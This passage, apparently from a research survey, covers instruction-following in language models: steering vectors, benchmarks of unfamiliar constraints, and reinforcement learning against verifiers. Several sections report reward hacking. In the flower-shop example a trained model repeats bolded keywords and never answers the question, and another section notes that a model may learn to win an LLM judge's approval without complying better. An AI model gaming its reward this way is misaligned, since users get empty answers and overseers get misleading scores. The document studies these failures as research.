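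*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used probes to predict which of the conflicting instructions in a prompt a model would follow. It points out that an accurate probe shouldn't be surprising, because a model that sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes the other must represent the difference somewhere. Its best probe reached 0.97, but surface features of the prompts alone reached about 0.80, so a fair estimate of what the activations add is 17 points, not the 47 points above chance. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which also predicts success before the model starts writing, includes a similar check using a probe given only the number of words in the prompt.

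To test whether the model uses the direction they had found, Heo and colleagues pushed its activations along it. This improved compliance more than pushing in random directions did, and it didn't reduce response quality, but the gains were small. The direction therefore affects compliance somewhat, but not enough to explain most failures.

### Adding a constraint without writing it

Stolfo and colleagues built their directions from the instructions themselves instead of from successes and failures. They paired each request with a version that also contained an instruction, such as a request for facts about the footballer Lionel Messi with and without "ensuring the output is valid JSON". Let **x***ᵢ* and **x***ᵢ*⁺ be the activations at the last token of the two versions. The average difference over *N* pairs is the steering vector:

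$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{x}_i^{+} - \mathbf{x}_i\right)$$

Averaging over many requests cancels out most of what is specific to any one request, such as a mention of Messi, and leaves a vector for what the instruction adds. The researchers then added this vector to the activations at one layer of the model for every token. For format instructions, they scaled it so that the activations moved as far in that direction as they normally do when the instruction is in the prompt.

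They tested four models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Without a format instruction in the prompt, models met the constraint about 10% of the time by accident. Adding the vector raised this to about 30%. Written instructions alone raised it to 60% to 90%, so the vector captured only part of the effect of a written instruction. Adding the vector to prompts that already had the instruction clearly helped two of the four models.

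A single vector works less well when the response must end with a particular sentence that differs from prompt to prompt. The vector is an average over these prompts, so it can represent the general idea of a required ending but probably not the sentence itself.

Length was easier to adjust. As the researchers increased the strength of a vector for brevity, one movie plot shrank from 324 words to 81 and then to 23. With the same vector, Phi-3 more often kept to limits of one to five sentences. Any push towards shorter responses makes a maximum easier to meet, so this doesn't show that the model counted better.

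The researchers built a vector from the model's activations on prompts that banned a word, but adding it made the word more likely to appear. They made the word less likely by building a vector from requests to include it and then subtracting that vector. A ban has to name the word, and this mention seems to have affected the activations more strongly than the "not" did at the point where they were measured.

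That could explain why a ban sometimes backfires, but the models must also represent the "not" somewhere, because in CSE newer models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when it was the only constraint. A single vector from one point in the prompt may miss the part of the computation that turns a mention into a prohibition.

Steering can rule out lack of skill, one of the four causes. In the SAP example, subtracting the vector for "step" produced a self-described "comprehensive guide" that avoided the word, so the model was able to write one despite its earlier failure. The result can't show whether the model had stopped attending to the ban or the topic had influenced the output more than the ban did, since steering away from the word would help in both cases.

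### When written reasoning helps and when it hurts

Written reasoning could help with more than one of the causes. A draft lets the model count words before answering, and restating a constraint places it closer to the text it applies to. But long reasoning also puts more text between the original instruction and the answer.

So far, reasoning before answering has helped most clearly on LogicIF's long procedures, where Claude Sonnet 4 did much better with it. Keeping track of intermediate results is a large part of that task, so the gain probably comes mostly from skill at carrying out the procedures. Reasoning may not help as much with a ban on commas.

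In CSE, reasoning sometimes lowered measured compliance by using up the output limit, and DeepSeek V4 Pro handled more constraints when the limit was higher. The instructions hadn't changed, so the difference can't come from misunderstanding them. An instruction to plan before writing didn't consistently improve compliance beyond the effect of the higher limit.

Reasoning can also break a constraint directly when the answer tags are missing and the verifiers score the reasoning along with the answer. This often happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tended to meet all the constraints when it marked its answer properly. A user who receives the whole text still gets a response that breaks the rule, but the fix in that case is to separate the reasoning from the answer.

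A model's visible reasoning is also evidence of whether it understood a constraint it broke. Suppose a model writes a 134-word email when the limit is 120. If its reasoning states the limit correctly, the model didn't misread the number. If the reasoning also counts the email as 118 words, the error is in the counting. If the model restates the limit correctly but doesn't try to count, the reasoning is less informative, because it doesn't show whether the limit influenced the email.

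## Instructions unlike those seen in training

A model can also fail to follow an instruction because its training included nothing similar. Word limits such as the tenant's are common in fine-tuning data, so following one is weak evidence of how a model would handle an unfamiliar rule. A model may also cope with one kind of unfamiliar instruction and fail at another.

### Six ways an instruction can be new

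Each row of this table changes one thing between training and testing:

| What is new | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Summarise these notes" | "Give me the gist of these notes" |
| Task | Summaries and translations | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another |
| Constraint type | Word limits and required words | Only words whose length is a prime number |
| Value | At most 20 to 40 sentences | At most five sentences |
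| Combination | A word limit with a required date; a required date with a ban on commas | A word limit with a ban on commas |
| Length | One to three constraints in a prompt | Twelve constraints in a prompt |

New combinations need the most careful definition. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) requires that training include every part of a test item and the rule for joining the parts, but never the tested arrangement. For example, a model learns to turn "jump twice after run" into RUN JUMP JUMP and "run and turn left" into RUN LTURN. It is then tested on "jump twice and turn left", which should become JUMP JUMP LTURN.

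"Unseen" usually means absent from fine-tuning. Pretraining covers so much text that examples of most tasks probably appear in it somewhere.

### What outsiders can know about training data

Companies that sell language models seldom publish their fine-tuning data, so outsiders can almost never show that a model wasn't trained on a given instruction, though they can sometimes show that it was, for instance when the developer says so. Even if they had all the data, a search for the exact sentence would miss paraphrases and similar instructions.

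Researchers therefore often have to guess what a model was trained on. *Inverse IFEval*, for example, infers models' habits from widely used public datasets and its team's experience of preparing such data. The models it tests may have been trained on quite different data.

Researchers have two partial solutions. They can train their own models on known data, but this gives firm answers only about those models. They can also write new test instructions, but these may enter the training data of later models once they are public.

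### Early tests on unseen tasks and wordings

The first large studies of instruction tuning tested whether it helped models with new tasks. Wei and Bosma (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tuned a model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions, then tested it on task types excluded from the tuning. The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in the prompt. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports a similar result for T0, which matched or beat every version of GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from unseen tasks.

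Models performed worse when instructions were worded differently from those in their training data. For *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) asked 36 graduate students in language processing to describe standard test tasks in their own words. They then compared the resulting 319 instructions with ones from the models' training data.

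All five models in the main comparison did worse with the new wordings, by 2.2 to 5.6 percentage points. The average in the detailed results is 3.8 points, although the text of the study gives more than five. Much of the loss came from two versions of Alpaca on tasks with several possible categories, where the smaller version's accuracy fell from 32% to 16%. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, no model lost more than 2.2 points. The loss may have been smaller there because the new wordings were closer to those used in training, as measured by the models' internal representations.

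Sun and colleagues also gave Flan-T5, a model tuned on an expanded version of FLAN's data, instructions from its training data that belonged to a different task with the same form of answer. On average, the model did better with these wrong but familiar instructions than with correct but unfamiliar ones. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar wordings didn't shrink as the model grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

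### Learning the form of the answer

A wrong instruction could work this well if the model used instructions mainly to determine the form of its answer. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) tested this idea by removing most of the instruction text from the training data. The study used a public collection of more than 800 tasks, each with a written definition. Kung and Peng cut the definitions of classification tasks down to the list of allowed labels and deleted the definitions of free-text tasks.

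A small model trained and tested with these reduced definitions scored almost as well as one given the full definitions. But each prompt also included two worked examples, which could reveal the task alone. The result shows that the definitions added little to the examples, but it is weaker evidence that the model couldn't use a definition when it needed one.

Their comparison with random guessing is more convincing. The untuned model gave the correct label 13% of the time. Tuning on one example per task raised this to 43%, but guessing randomly among the allowed labels would have scored 42.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from the model giving valid labels more often, 97% of the time instead of 27%. With 200 examples per task, the model reached 52%, so it eventually learned more than the answer format.

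Format errors can also make a model seem less capable than it is. T0 scored 34% on the same classification tasks, worse than guessing, because about a third of its answers weren't valid labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to valid labels, it scored 51%.

Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) found similar evidence in *Did You Read the Instructions?* by deleting different parts of task definitions. Performance fell substantially only when they removed the description of the output, especially the labels. They could delete 60% of the text without lowering performance.

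These findings don't extend to every tuned model. Alpaca, which was trained on a wide range of everyday requests, relied more on the definitions, and its score on free-text tasks fell from 44 to 35 when Kung and Peng removed them at test time. None of the models they tested had more than 7 billion parameters, and they couldn't study the training of private models such as ChatGPT.

### IFBench and unfamiliar constraints

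Later models learned to meet the constraints in IFEval, so researchers needed to know whether this skill extended to other constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to find out. It has 58 new constraint types, which the team either collected from people who use language models or wrote to cover basic skills. All of them are simple enough for a program to check. They include:

- keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions
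- starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet
- using at least ten palindromes of five or more letters
- writing every *n*th word in French
- copying a given span of words from the prompt

Most of the 300 test prompts add one or two of these constraints to a real user's request. The requests come from an unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, so the models were unlikely to have trained on these exact prompts. Human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request.

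Eleven of the 58 types are complete tasks of their own. In one, the model must list the European capitals above a certain latitude from north to south, so it can fail by getting the geography wrong.

Scores were far lower than on IFEval. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, all leading models in mid-2025, scored below 50%. The team also tested smaller open models before and after extra RLVR training on constraints:

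| Model and training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, then preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B, then its original RLVR | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B, preference training, then RLVR on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, as released | 74.7 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, then RLVR on constraints | 89.1 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct, as released | 61.7 | 16.7 |
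| OLMo 2 Instruct, then RLVR on constraints | 74.5 | 44.6 |

Several of the team's other trained models scored about 54 to 56 on IFBench. In a second form of the test, where a model revises an earlier response to meet a constraint, one version of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 72.9. The team reports that its trained models beat most leading models of the time, but not o3.

These scores are more than a year old, and newer models probably do better. Ai2, the research institute behind IFBench, reports that the benchmarking organisation Artificial Analysis has added the test to its Intelligence Index, a combined score for comparing models. This gives developers a reason to improve their IFBench scores, and the constraints and verifiers are public. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* still describes the constraints as "out-of-domain", but a newer model could score highly because it has been trained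 on them.

### Training runs with known data

Pyatkin and colleagues also ran experiments that controlled which constraint types the model was trained on. Most started from the preference-trained Tülu 3 and used IFEval's 25 constraint types, a new set of 29 called IFTrain, or both.

One experiment varied the values in the training constraints. An IFEval prompt might set a limit of five sentences, for example, while the training prompts set limits of 20 to 40. A model trained on values outside the test range consistently scored lower on IFEval than one trained on the test range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as the one trained on the test range, and often better.

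Unfamiliar numbers may not be the only reason for the lower score. Most responses stay under 40 sentences anyway, so training with a limit that high teaches a model little about keeping to five. This matters especially in RLVR, which trains a model by comparing several responses to the same prompt. If every response meets the constraint, the model has no difference to learn from. Training on tight limits and testing on loose ones would show whether unfamiliar numbers lower the score on their own.

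In another experiment, the team left out one category of constraint at a time. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most. Leaving out letter case or format constraints made little difference, and the model still scored about 90%.

This could mean that skill with letter case and format carries over from other constraints, but the model was already good at both. Before the extra training, it met 94% of format constraints and 83% of letter-case constraints, compared with 79% for keywords and 69% for length. Format in particular had little room to improve. Each category's effect on the total score also depends on how many of IFEval's constraints it contains, so these results don't show which categories' skills transfer best.

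The team also varied how many of IFEval's own constraint types they trained on, adding 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 to all 29 IFTrain types. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores depended less on the number. Training on more of IFEval's constraints therefore seems to help mainly on IFEval.

### Whether the gap shows overfitting

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's constraints, meaning that they have learned those 25 types without gaining a general ability to follow constraints. They infer this from the large gap between the two scores, which is not in doubt. The inference also depends on the tests being equally hard, the models having practised IFEval's constraints, and this practice having taught them a narrow skill.

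The tests almost certainly differ in difficulty. The team deliberately included challenging constraints, and a model trained on neither kind would probably do better at writing at least 400 words than at using only words of prime length. The gap between the scores therefore can't be used to measure overfitting. Human scores on both tests would give some idea of the difference in difficulty, although different things are hard for people and for models.

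There is some evidence that models have been trained on IFEval's constraint types. Pyatkin and colleagues cite the technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which describes making training data from them. Other developers may well have done the same, since many report IFEval scores, but for most commercial models this is a guess.

The table of scores gives better evidence that practice matters. OLMo 2 after constraint training scored lower on IFEval than Tülu 3 with its original RLVR (74.5 against 82.4), but much higher on IFBench (44.6 against 28.9). Difficulty alone can't explain this reversal, because if IFBench were only a harder test of the same skill, the model that did better on IFEval should usually do better on IFBench too.

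Two training runs from the same Tülu 3 model reached similar IFEval scores, 89.7 and 92.2, but their IFBench scores were 30.6 and 44.6. The runs probably differed in their training prompts, so the cause of the IFBench difference isn't clear. Still, a high IFEval score evidently doesn't guarantee much skill with other constraints.

Tülu 3's IFBench score rose at every stage of training, from 20.7 to 25.5 and then 28.9, and its IFEval score rose too. The skill therefore transferred, though only partly. "Overfitting" often means that a model gets better at what it practises while getting worse, or at least no better, at everything else, and Tülu 3 did not follow this pattern.

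The gains from constraint training may also overstate how well models learn to handle new types. IFTrain is meant to be separate from IFBench, but the published lists overlap. Both contain a constraint to use a keyword as a particular word of a particular sentence. Others are close relatives:

| In the training set | In IFBench |
|---|---|
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes of five or more letters |
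| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
| Never repeat a word | Repeat no word more than a few times |

For these constraints, IFBench tests new values or longer versions of a familiar type. Tülu 3's score on the IFBench category that contains palindromes and repeated words rose from 7% to 48%, probably in part because the model had trained on constraints of the same type.

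Both difficulty and lack of practice therefore contribute to the gap, but the experiments don't show how much each does. To separate the two effects, researchers could divide a pool of constraint types in half, train a separate model on each half, and test both models on the whole pool. Each type would be familiar to one model and new to the other, so its difficulty would affect both scores equally.

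### Small changes to familiar prompts

A model may also fail when a prompt changes only slightly. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* introduces IFEval++, which adds nine variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three variants reword the prompt, and three add a compatible constraint that the verifiers don't score, such as separating paragraphs with a blank line. The last three change a value in the constraint, for example from at least 400 words to around 450, or change the task if the constraint has no value.

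The main measure, reliable@10, is the share of prompts for which a model passes the original and all nine variants. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but its reliable@10 was 78.4%. For Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, the figures were 58.0% and 22.2%.

As with long lists of constraints, much of this drop happens because the model has more chances to fail. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time, so the drop doesn't show that the variants are harder than the originals.

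The results for each kind of variant are more informative. Subtracting the share of cases where a model passed the original and all three variants of one kind from its score on the originals gives the share where it passed the original but failed at least one variant:

| Model | Reworded | Constraint added | Value or task changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.5% | 9.4% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 12.1% | 11.5% |
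| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.2% | 20.6% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16.6% | 24.7% | 23.8% |

All four models handled rewording better than the other changes, and it seldom made the stronger ones fail. Wording is thus a smaller problem for them than it was for the models of 2023, although Sun and colleagues measured average accuracy on different tasks. These figures also leave out cases where a model failed the original instruction but passed a reworded version, which would show the same sensitivity to wording.

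Changing a value in an instruction can make a model less likely to comply, even when the change makes the constraint easier to meet. In a pilot test, Qwen3 8B received 48 writing tasks with word counts from 50 to 800, in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail. Any response within the first limit is also within the second, so greater difficulty can't explain the failures. Training data may contain more round numbers like 600, but the model could also be responding erratically to any change in the prompt.

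### New combinations of familiar requirements

The constraints added in IFEval++ come close to testing new combinations of instructions. Each one is compatible with the original prompt, and the score covers only the original constraints. Llama 3.3 70B passed the original but failed at least one of the three expanded versions in 12% of cases, compared with 3% for reworded versions. But the expanded prompts are also longer, and compliance usually falls as constraints are added. People outside Meta also can't easily tell which of these combinations the model was trained on.

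Pyatkin and colleagues varied the number of constraints in each training prompt. Models trained on up to five or six constraints did better on both IFEval and IFBench than models trained on up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on only a few constraints per prompt can handle many, which is the harder problem for users.

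It also doesn't test unseen combinations. The 54 types in IFEval and IFTrain form 1,431 pairs, and most of the team's experiments used at least 60,000 training prompts. Even if prompts averaged one pair each, each pair would appear about 40 times. A proper test would keep certain pairs out of training but include both types from each in other pairs. It would then compare results on the held-out pairs with results on familiar pairs of the same length and difficulty.

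### Instructions that go against habit

Some instructions are unusual because they ask for the opposite of what training normally rewards. *Inverse IFEval* has 1,012 questions covering eight types of such instructions, half in English and half in Chinese. One prompt asks for ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs. Another asks ten easy questions and tells the model to get only five right. LLM judges grade the responses. They agreed with human experts 98% of the time after the team chose the best judge and prompt for each type.

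These are some of the English scores from September 2025:

| Model | All eight types | Flawed question | Deliberate errors in the text | Code without comments | Unusual format | Deliberately wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 75.7 | 56.7 | 88.4 | 82.9 | 68.4 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 73.7 | 60.0 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 72.7 | 75.3 |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 67.2 | 29.6 | 83.7 | 80.1 | 47.5 | 90.3 |
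| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 54.2 | 5.9 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 40.3 | 34.8 | 35.7 | 85.4 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 34.4 | 17.8 | 38.0 | 72.0 | 30.3 | 0.0 |

Among the models compared, Qwen3 235B Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on this test, so the two benchmarks measure partly different abilities. The researchers attribute the low scores to "cognitive inertia", a tendency to repeat patterns from training even when the prompt forbids them.

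That explanation fits the formatting results well. A model that has learned to put advice in bullet points may do so even when told not to, though continuous prose isn't otherwise hard to write. But such habits don't always override instructions, since all six models did fairly well at leaving comments out of code.

Other types test more than resistance to habit. To get exactly five of ten questions wrong, a model must know the answers and keep count. Safety training might also make it reluctant to give false information. The flawed questions contain only ordinary instructions. In one, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must choose their total output over 20 days. The right answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A good response would point out that no option is correct. The instruction doesn't include this, so a model that picks the nearest option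 has followed it too literally.

When asked to give deliberately wrong answers, Qwen3 235B Thinking scored 58% with English prompts and 95% with Chinese ones. A general habit of answering correctly should have affected both scores. To measure the effect of habit more directly, researchers could pair each unusual instruction with an ordinary one of similar difficulty, such as a request for code with exactly three comments and one for code with none.

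## What training and prompting can change

Developers can train a model to comply more often, and users can reword a prompt, ask for a revision or try again. The most studied method for training models to follow constraints is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the programs that score compliance also supply the reward. Sequential instruction tuning, by contrast, mainly teaches a model to attempt every step.

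### Training a model against verifiers

Pyatkin and colleagues call their version of this training IF-RLVR. It repeats five steps:

1. Take a request from a public fine-tuning dataset and attach one to six constraints, using a list of known conflicts to avoid contradictions.
2. Have the model write 16 responses.
3. Run every constraint's verifier on every response.
4. Add up the results to give each response one reward.
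5. Update the model so that the better responses become more likely.

If a prompt has *n* constraints, and *vᵢ* is 1 when the response meets constraint *i* and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i$$

The multiplier *mᵢ* and the weight *wᵢ* let developers make some constraints count for more than others.

The update uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others for the same prompt. The advantage of response *j* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

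$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

A response becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Most of the team's experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, and 2,000 updates took about a day on eight GPUs.

This training doesn't require anyone to write good responses, but the model must sometimes produce one by itself. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked whether two small models could do this before training them. Scores on IFEval were more than 20% higher when a prompt counted as passed if any of 64 attempts succeeded than when the models had only one attempt. The models could therefore already write compliant responses to many of the prompts they usually failed.

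### Rewarding each constraint or only full compliance

The reward can give partial credit for each constraint or pay only for full compliance. Suppose a model writes five versions of the tenant's email, which has a length limit, a required date and a closing phone number. The table gives each email's reward under both schemes, and how far that reward is from the average of the five:

| Email | Constraints met | Per-constraint reward | Difference from average | All-or-nothing reward | Difference from average |
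|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 | −0.53 | 0 | −0.2 |
| B | Date | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.2 |
| C | Date, phone number | 0.67 | +0.13 | 0 | −0.2 |
| D | Length, date | 0.67 | +0.13 | 0 | −0.2 |
| E | All three | 1 | +0.47 | 1 | +0.8 |

Without email E, every all-or-nothing reward would be zero and the model would learn nothing from this prompt. The per-constraint reward would still favour C and D over A and B. But it would also make C more likely even though C breaks the length limit, and it would give C and D the same reward even though they fail in different ways. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls these problems sparsity and ambiguity, and proposes rewarding individual tokens instead of whole responses.

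In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the two rewards directly. They trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on prompts with more than five constraints each, then measured the joint rate on seven benchmarks. The per-constraint reward did better in 17 of the 21 comparisons, but by only 0.7 points on average. The largest gap was on IFBench, where Qwen3 4B scored 36.9 with the per-constraint reward and 34.1 with the other.

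Partial credit can also hinder learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B on prompts with pairs of constraints from IFBench. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward.

Their explanation is that training favours responses that are already common. In the simplest version of their analysis, the push towards a response *y* is its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average:

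$$\text{push}(y) = \pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar{r}\bigr)$$

Suppose 60% of a model's responses meet only the easier of two constraints, 1% meet both and the rest meet neither. If partial credit gives 0.5 for meeting one constraint and 1 for meeting both, the average reward is 0.31. Training reinforces each type of response in proportion to its frequency multiplied by how far its reward is above the average. This is 0.6 × 0.19, or 0.114, for meeting only the easier constraint and 0.01 × 0.69, or about 0.007, for meeting both, so training reinforces partial compliance about 16 times as strongly as full compliance. With the all-or-nothing reward, the average is 0.01, so training slightly discourages partial compliance and reinforces only full compliance.

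The number of constraints may explain why different rewards worked better in the two studies. A small model rarely meets more than five constraints at once, so the all-or-nothing reward gives it few successes to learn from. With two constraints, successes are more common. But Shang and colleagues found pairs of constraints that the model learned quickly with partial credit and failed to learn without it, even though one constraint in each pair was much easier than the other at the start. They suggest changing the reward during training, and cite earlier work that began with partial credit and switched to all-or-nothing once the model had some complete successes. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), a newer method, still rewards the share of constraints met.

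Zhang and colleagues avoid the choice with hindsight instruction replay, which removes the constraints that a response missed and treats the response as a success on the shorter prompt. Email C, for example, becomes a correct answer to a request for an email with a date and a phone number. The model trains on both versions of the prompt, so it can learn that Email C failed only because of the length limit.

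Replay beat both reward schemes in all 21 comparisons and scored an average of 3.2 points higher than the per-constraint reward. The method picks varied failures early in training and nearly compliant ones later. Picking failures at random still gave an average gain of 1.9 points, so most of the benefit comes from rewriting the prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged constraints in both training and testing, which could inflate scores on benchmarks that need an LLM judge.

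### Results for Tülu and the comparison with DPO

IF-RLVR raised the score of the preference-trained Tülu 3 8B by 11.1 points on IFEval, to 92.2, and by 19.1 points on IFBench, to 44.6. The introduction to Pyatkin and colleagues' paper gives the IFBench score as 45.9, but the paper's tables list 44.6 for Tülu and 45.9 for a trained version of Qwen2.5. The introduction also uses the finished Tülu 3 as the starting point, although training began from the preference-trained version.

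The team also compared GRPO with DPO, the common method of preference training, on the same 31,751 prompts:

| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after supervised tuning | None | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 after preference training | None | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO was clearly better than DPO on IFEval, where DPO slightly lowered the preference-trained model's score. When both methods started from that model, their IFBench scores differed by only 1.3 points, or about four of the benchmark's 300 prompts, so the difference could easily be chance.

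DPO needs a fully compliant response for every prompt, and the five models that supplied responses rarely produced one for difficult prompts. Of the fully compliant responses, 54% had to meet only one constraint and 2% had to meet five. The prompts shared by the DPO and GRPO runs were therefore probably easy, which may explain why this GRPO run scored only 30.6 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 for the main run. RLVR can also train on prompts without a known compliant response, if the model earns partial credit or occasionally succeeds.

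IFEval and IFBench have at most three constraints per prompt, so these gains don't show how training affects compliance with long lists of constraints. Newer recipes still train mostly on short lists. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses two to six constraints per prompt and has a larger model write both the prompts and the verifiers. RECAST, a 2025 project by Guo and colleagues, trains on 13 or more. But Vasileva points out that RECAST reports results for only four difficulty levels, too few to show how compliance changes with each added constraint.

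### When constraints crowd out the task

IF-RLVR also made Tülu's ordinary answers worse. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares chat responses with those of a reference model, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Scores for school mathematics and general knowledge fell much less, from 84.3 to 83.2 on GSM8K and from 68.7 to 66.4 on MMLU.

In one extreme example, the prompt asked what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit and required at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted sections. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never solved the problem. The verifiers check only the constraints, so ignoring the question did not lower the model's score. Pyatkin and colleagues call this over-optimization.

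They also had GPT-4.1 rate responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts without showing it the constraints, and it gave higher ratings to those from before the training. This is weaker evidence of harm, because a response can look worse for obeying a constraint that the judge wasn't shown. For example, a summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet will read badly however well the model wrote it. AlpacaEval adds no such constraints, so the fall in that score is stronger evidence.

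The team's remedy combines the verifiers with a reward model, which scores how good a response is overall. If *V* is the reward from the verifiers, *S* is the quality score and *α* is a threshold, the final reward is:

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > \alpha \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le \alpha \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

If each constraint is worth one point, a good email that meets two of three constraints earns 3 and a poor one that meets all three earns 2.5, so good writing counts for more than one extra constraint.

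With this reward, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the scores on IFEval and IFBench reached only 86.1 and 30. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the loss in instruction following as slight, although most of the 19-point gain on IFBench had disappeared. The run also sampled eight responses per prompt instead of 16, so the new reward may not explain the whole difference.

Training on constraints doesn't always damage ordinary answers. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), reinforcement learning on IFEval changed Llama 3.1 8B's AlpacaEval win rate from 41.6% to 43.1% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 36.5% to 35.2%. These models and training runs differ from Tülu's in too many ways to show why their win rates changed so little.

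### Constraints that programs cannot check

Peng and colleagues' method, VerIF, uses programs to check constraints on length, format and keywords, and an LLM judge to check all others, such as tone. The judge is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model.

The programs give a response 1 if it meets every constraint they check and 0 otherwise, and the judge scores the remaining constraints the same way. The reward is the average of the two scores. A polite, complete email that runs over its word limit gets 0.5, the same as a rude one that meets every constraint the programs check.

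To get realistic prompts, the team started from existing responses and had a model write constraints that those responses already met. This produced about 22,000 prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints, of which about 78% needed the judge. The researchers then trained the supervised version of Tülu 3 on these prompts, using different combinations of programs and judges:

| Training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
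|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Programs and QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B for every constraint | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| QwQ-32B, without the programs' constraints | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Programs, without the judge's constraints | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Programs and Qwen2.5 72B | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

Multi-IF tests instructions over several turns and in several languages, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraints, including ones that need judgement. Training only on constraints that programs can check lowered the CFBench score from 63 to 59, so a model trained this way may get worse at following other constraints. Having the judge check every constraint lowered scores on these tests by less than three points, so checking some constraints with programs helped but wasn't essential.

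The choice of judge mattered more on IFEval. Qwen2.5 72B is larger than QwQ-32B but doesn't reason at length before answering, and the model trained with it as judge scored 7.6 points lower than the one trained with QwQ-32B. Peng and colleagues suggest that checking all the soft constraints in one pass requires step-by-step reasoning. They also found that rewards rose more when only the judge scored responses than when only the programs did, possibly because a model can learn to get higher scores from a judge without complying better.

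Reasoning judges are slow. QwQ-32B needed eight GPUs as a judge and took about 80% of the time in each training step. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on its verdicts ran on a single GPU and still brought Tülu to 80.0 on IFEval. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) also replaces the large judge with a small trained model, which estimates the probability that a response meets each soft constraint.

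Training with VerIF did little harm to general answers. On AlpacaEval 2, the supervised Tülu 3 rose from 7.9 to 22.0, while a small DeepSeek-R1 model fell from 16.6 to 15.5. The judge may have prevented the over-optimization seen in the flower-shop example, because a page of repeated keywords would fail most constraints on content or style. But this version of Tülu 3 had not yet had preference training, so it also had more room to improve than the one Pyatkin and colleagues trained.

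### Losing compliance through further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a general model on one subject can make it worse at following instructions. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on nutrition reduced how often it acknowledged that a query wasn't about food from 99.6% to 10.7%.

The study also used MathIF, which combines mathematics problems with constraints such as writing only in lowercase. Fine-tuning reduced the hard instruction-following score from 50.1% to 21.3%. To pass, a response must solve the problem correctly and follow every constraint.

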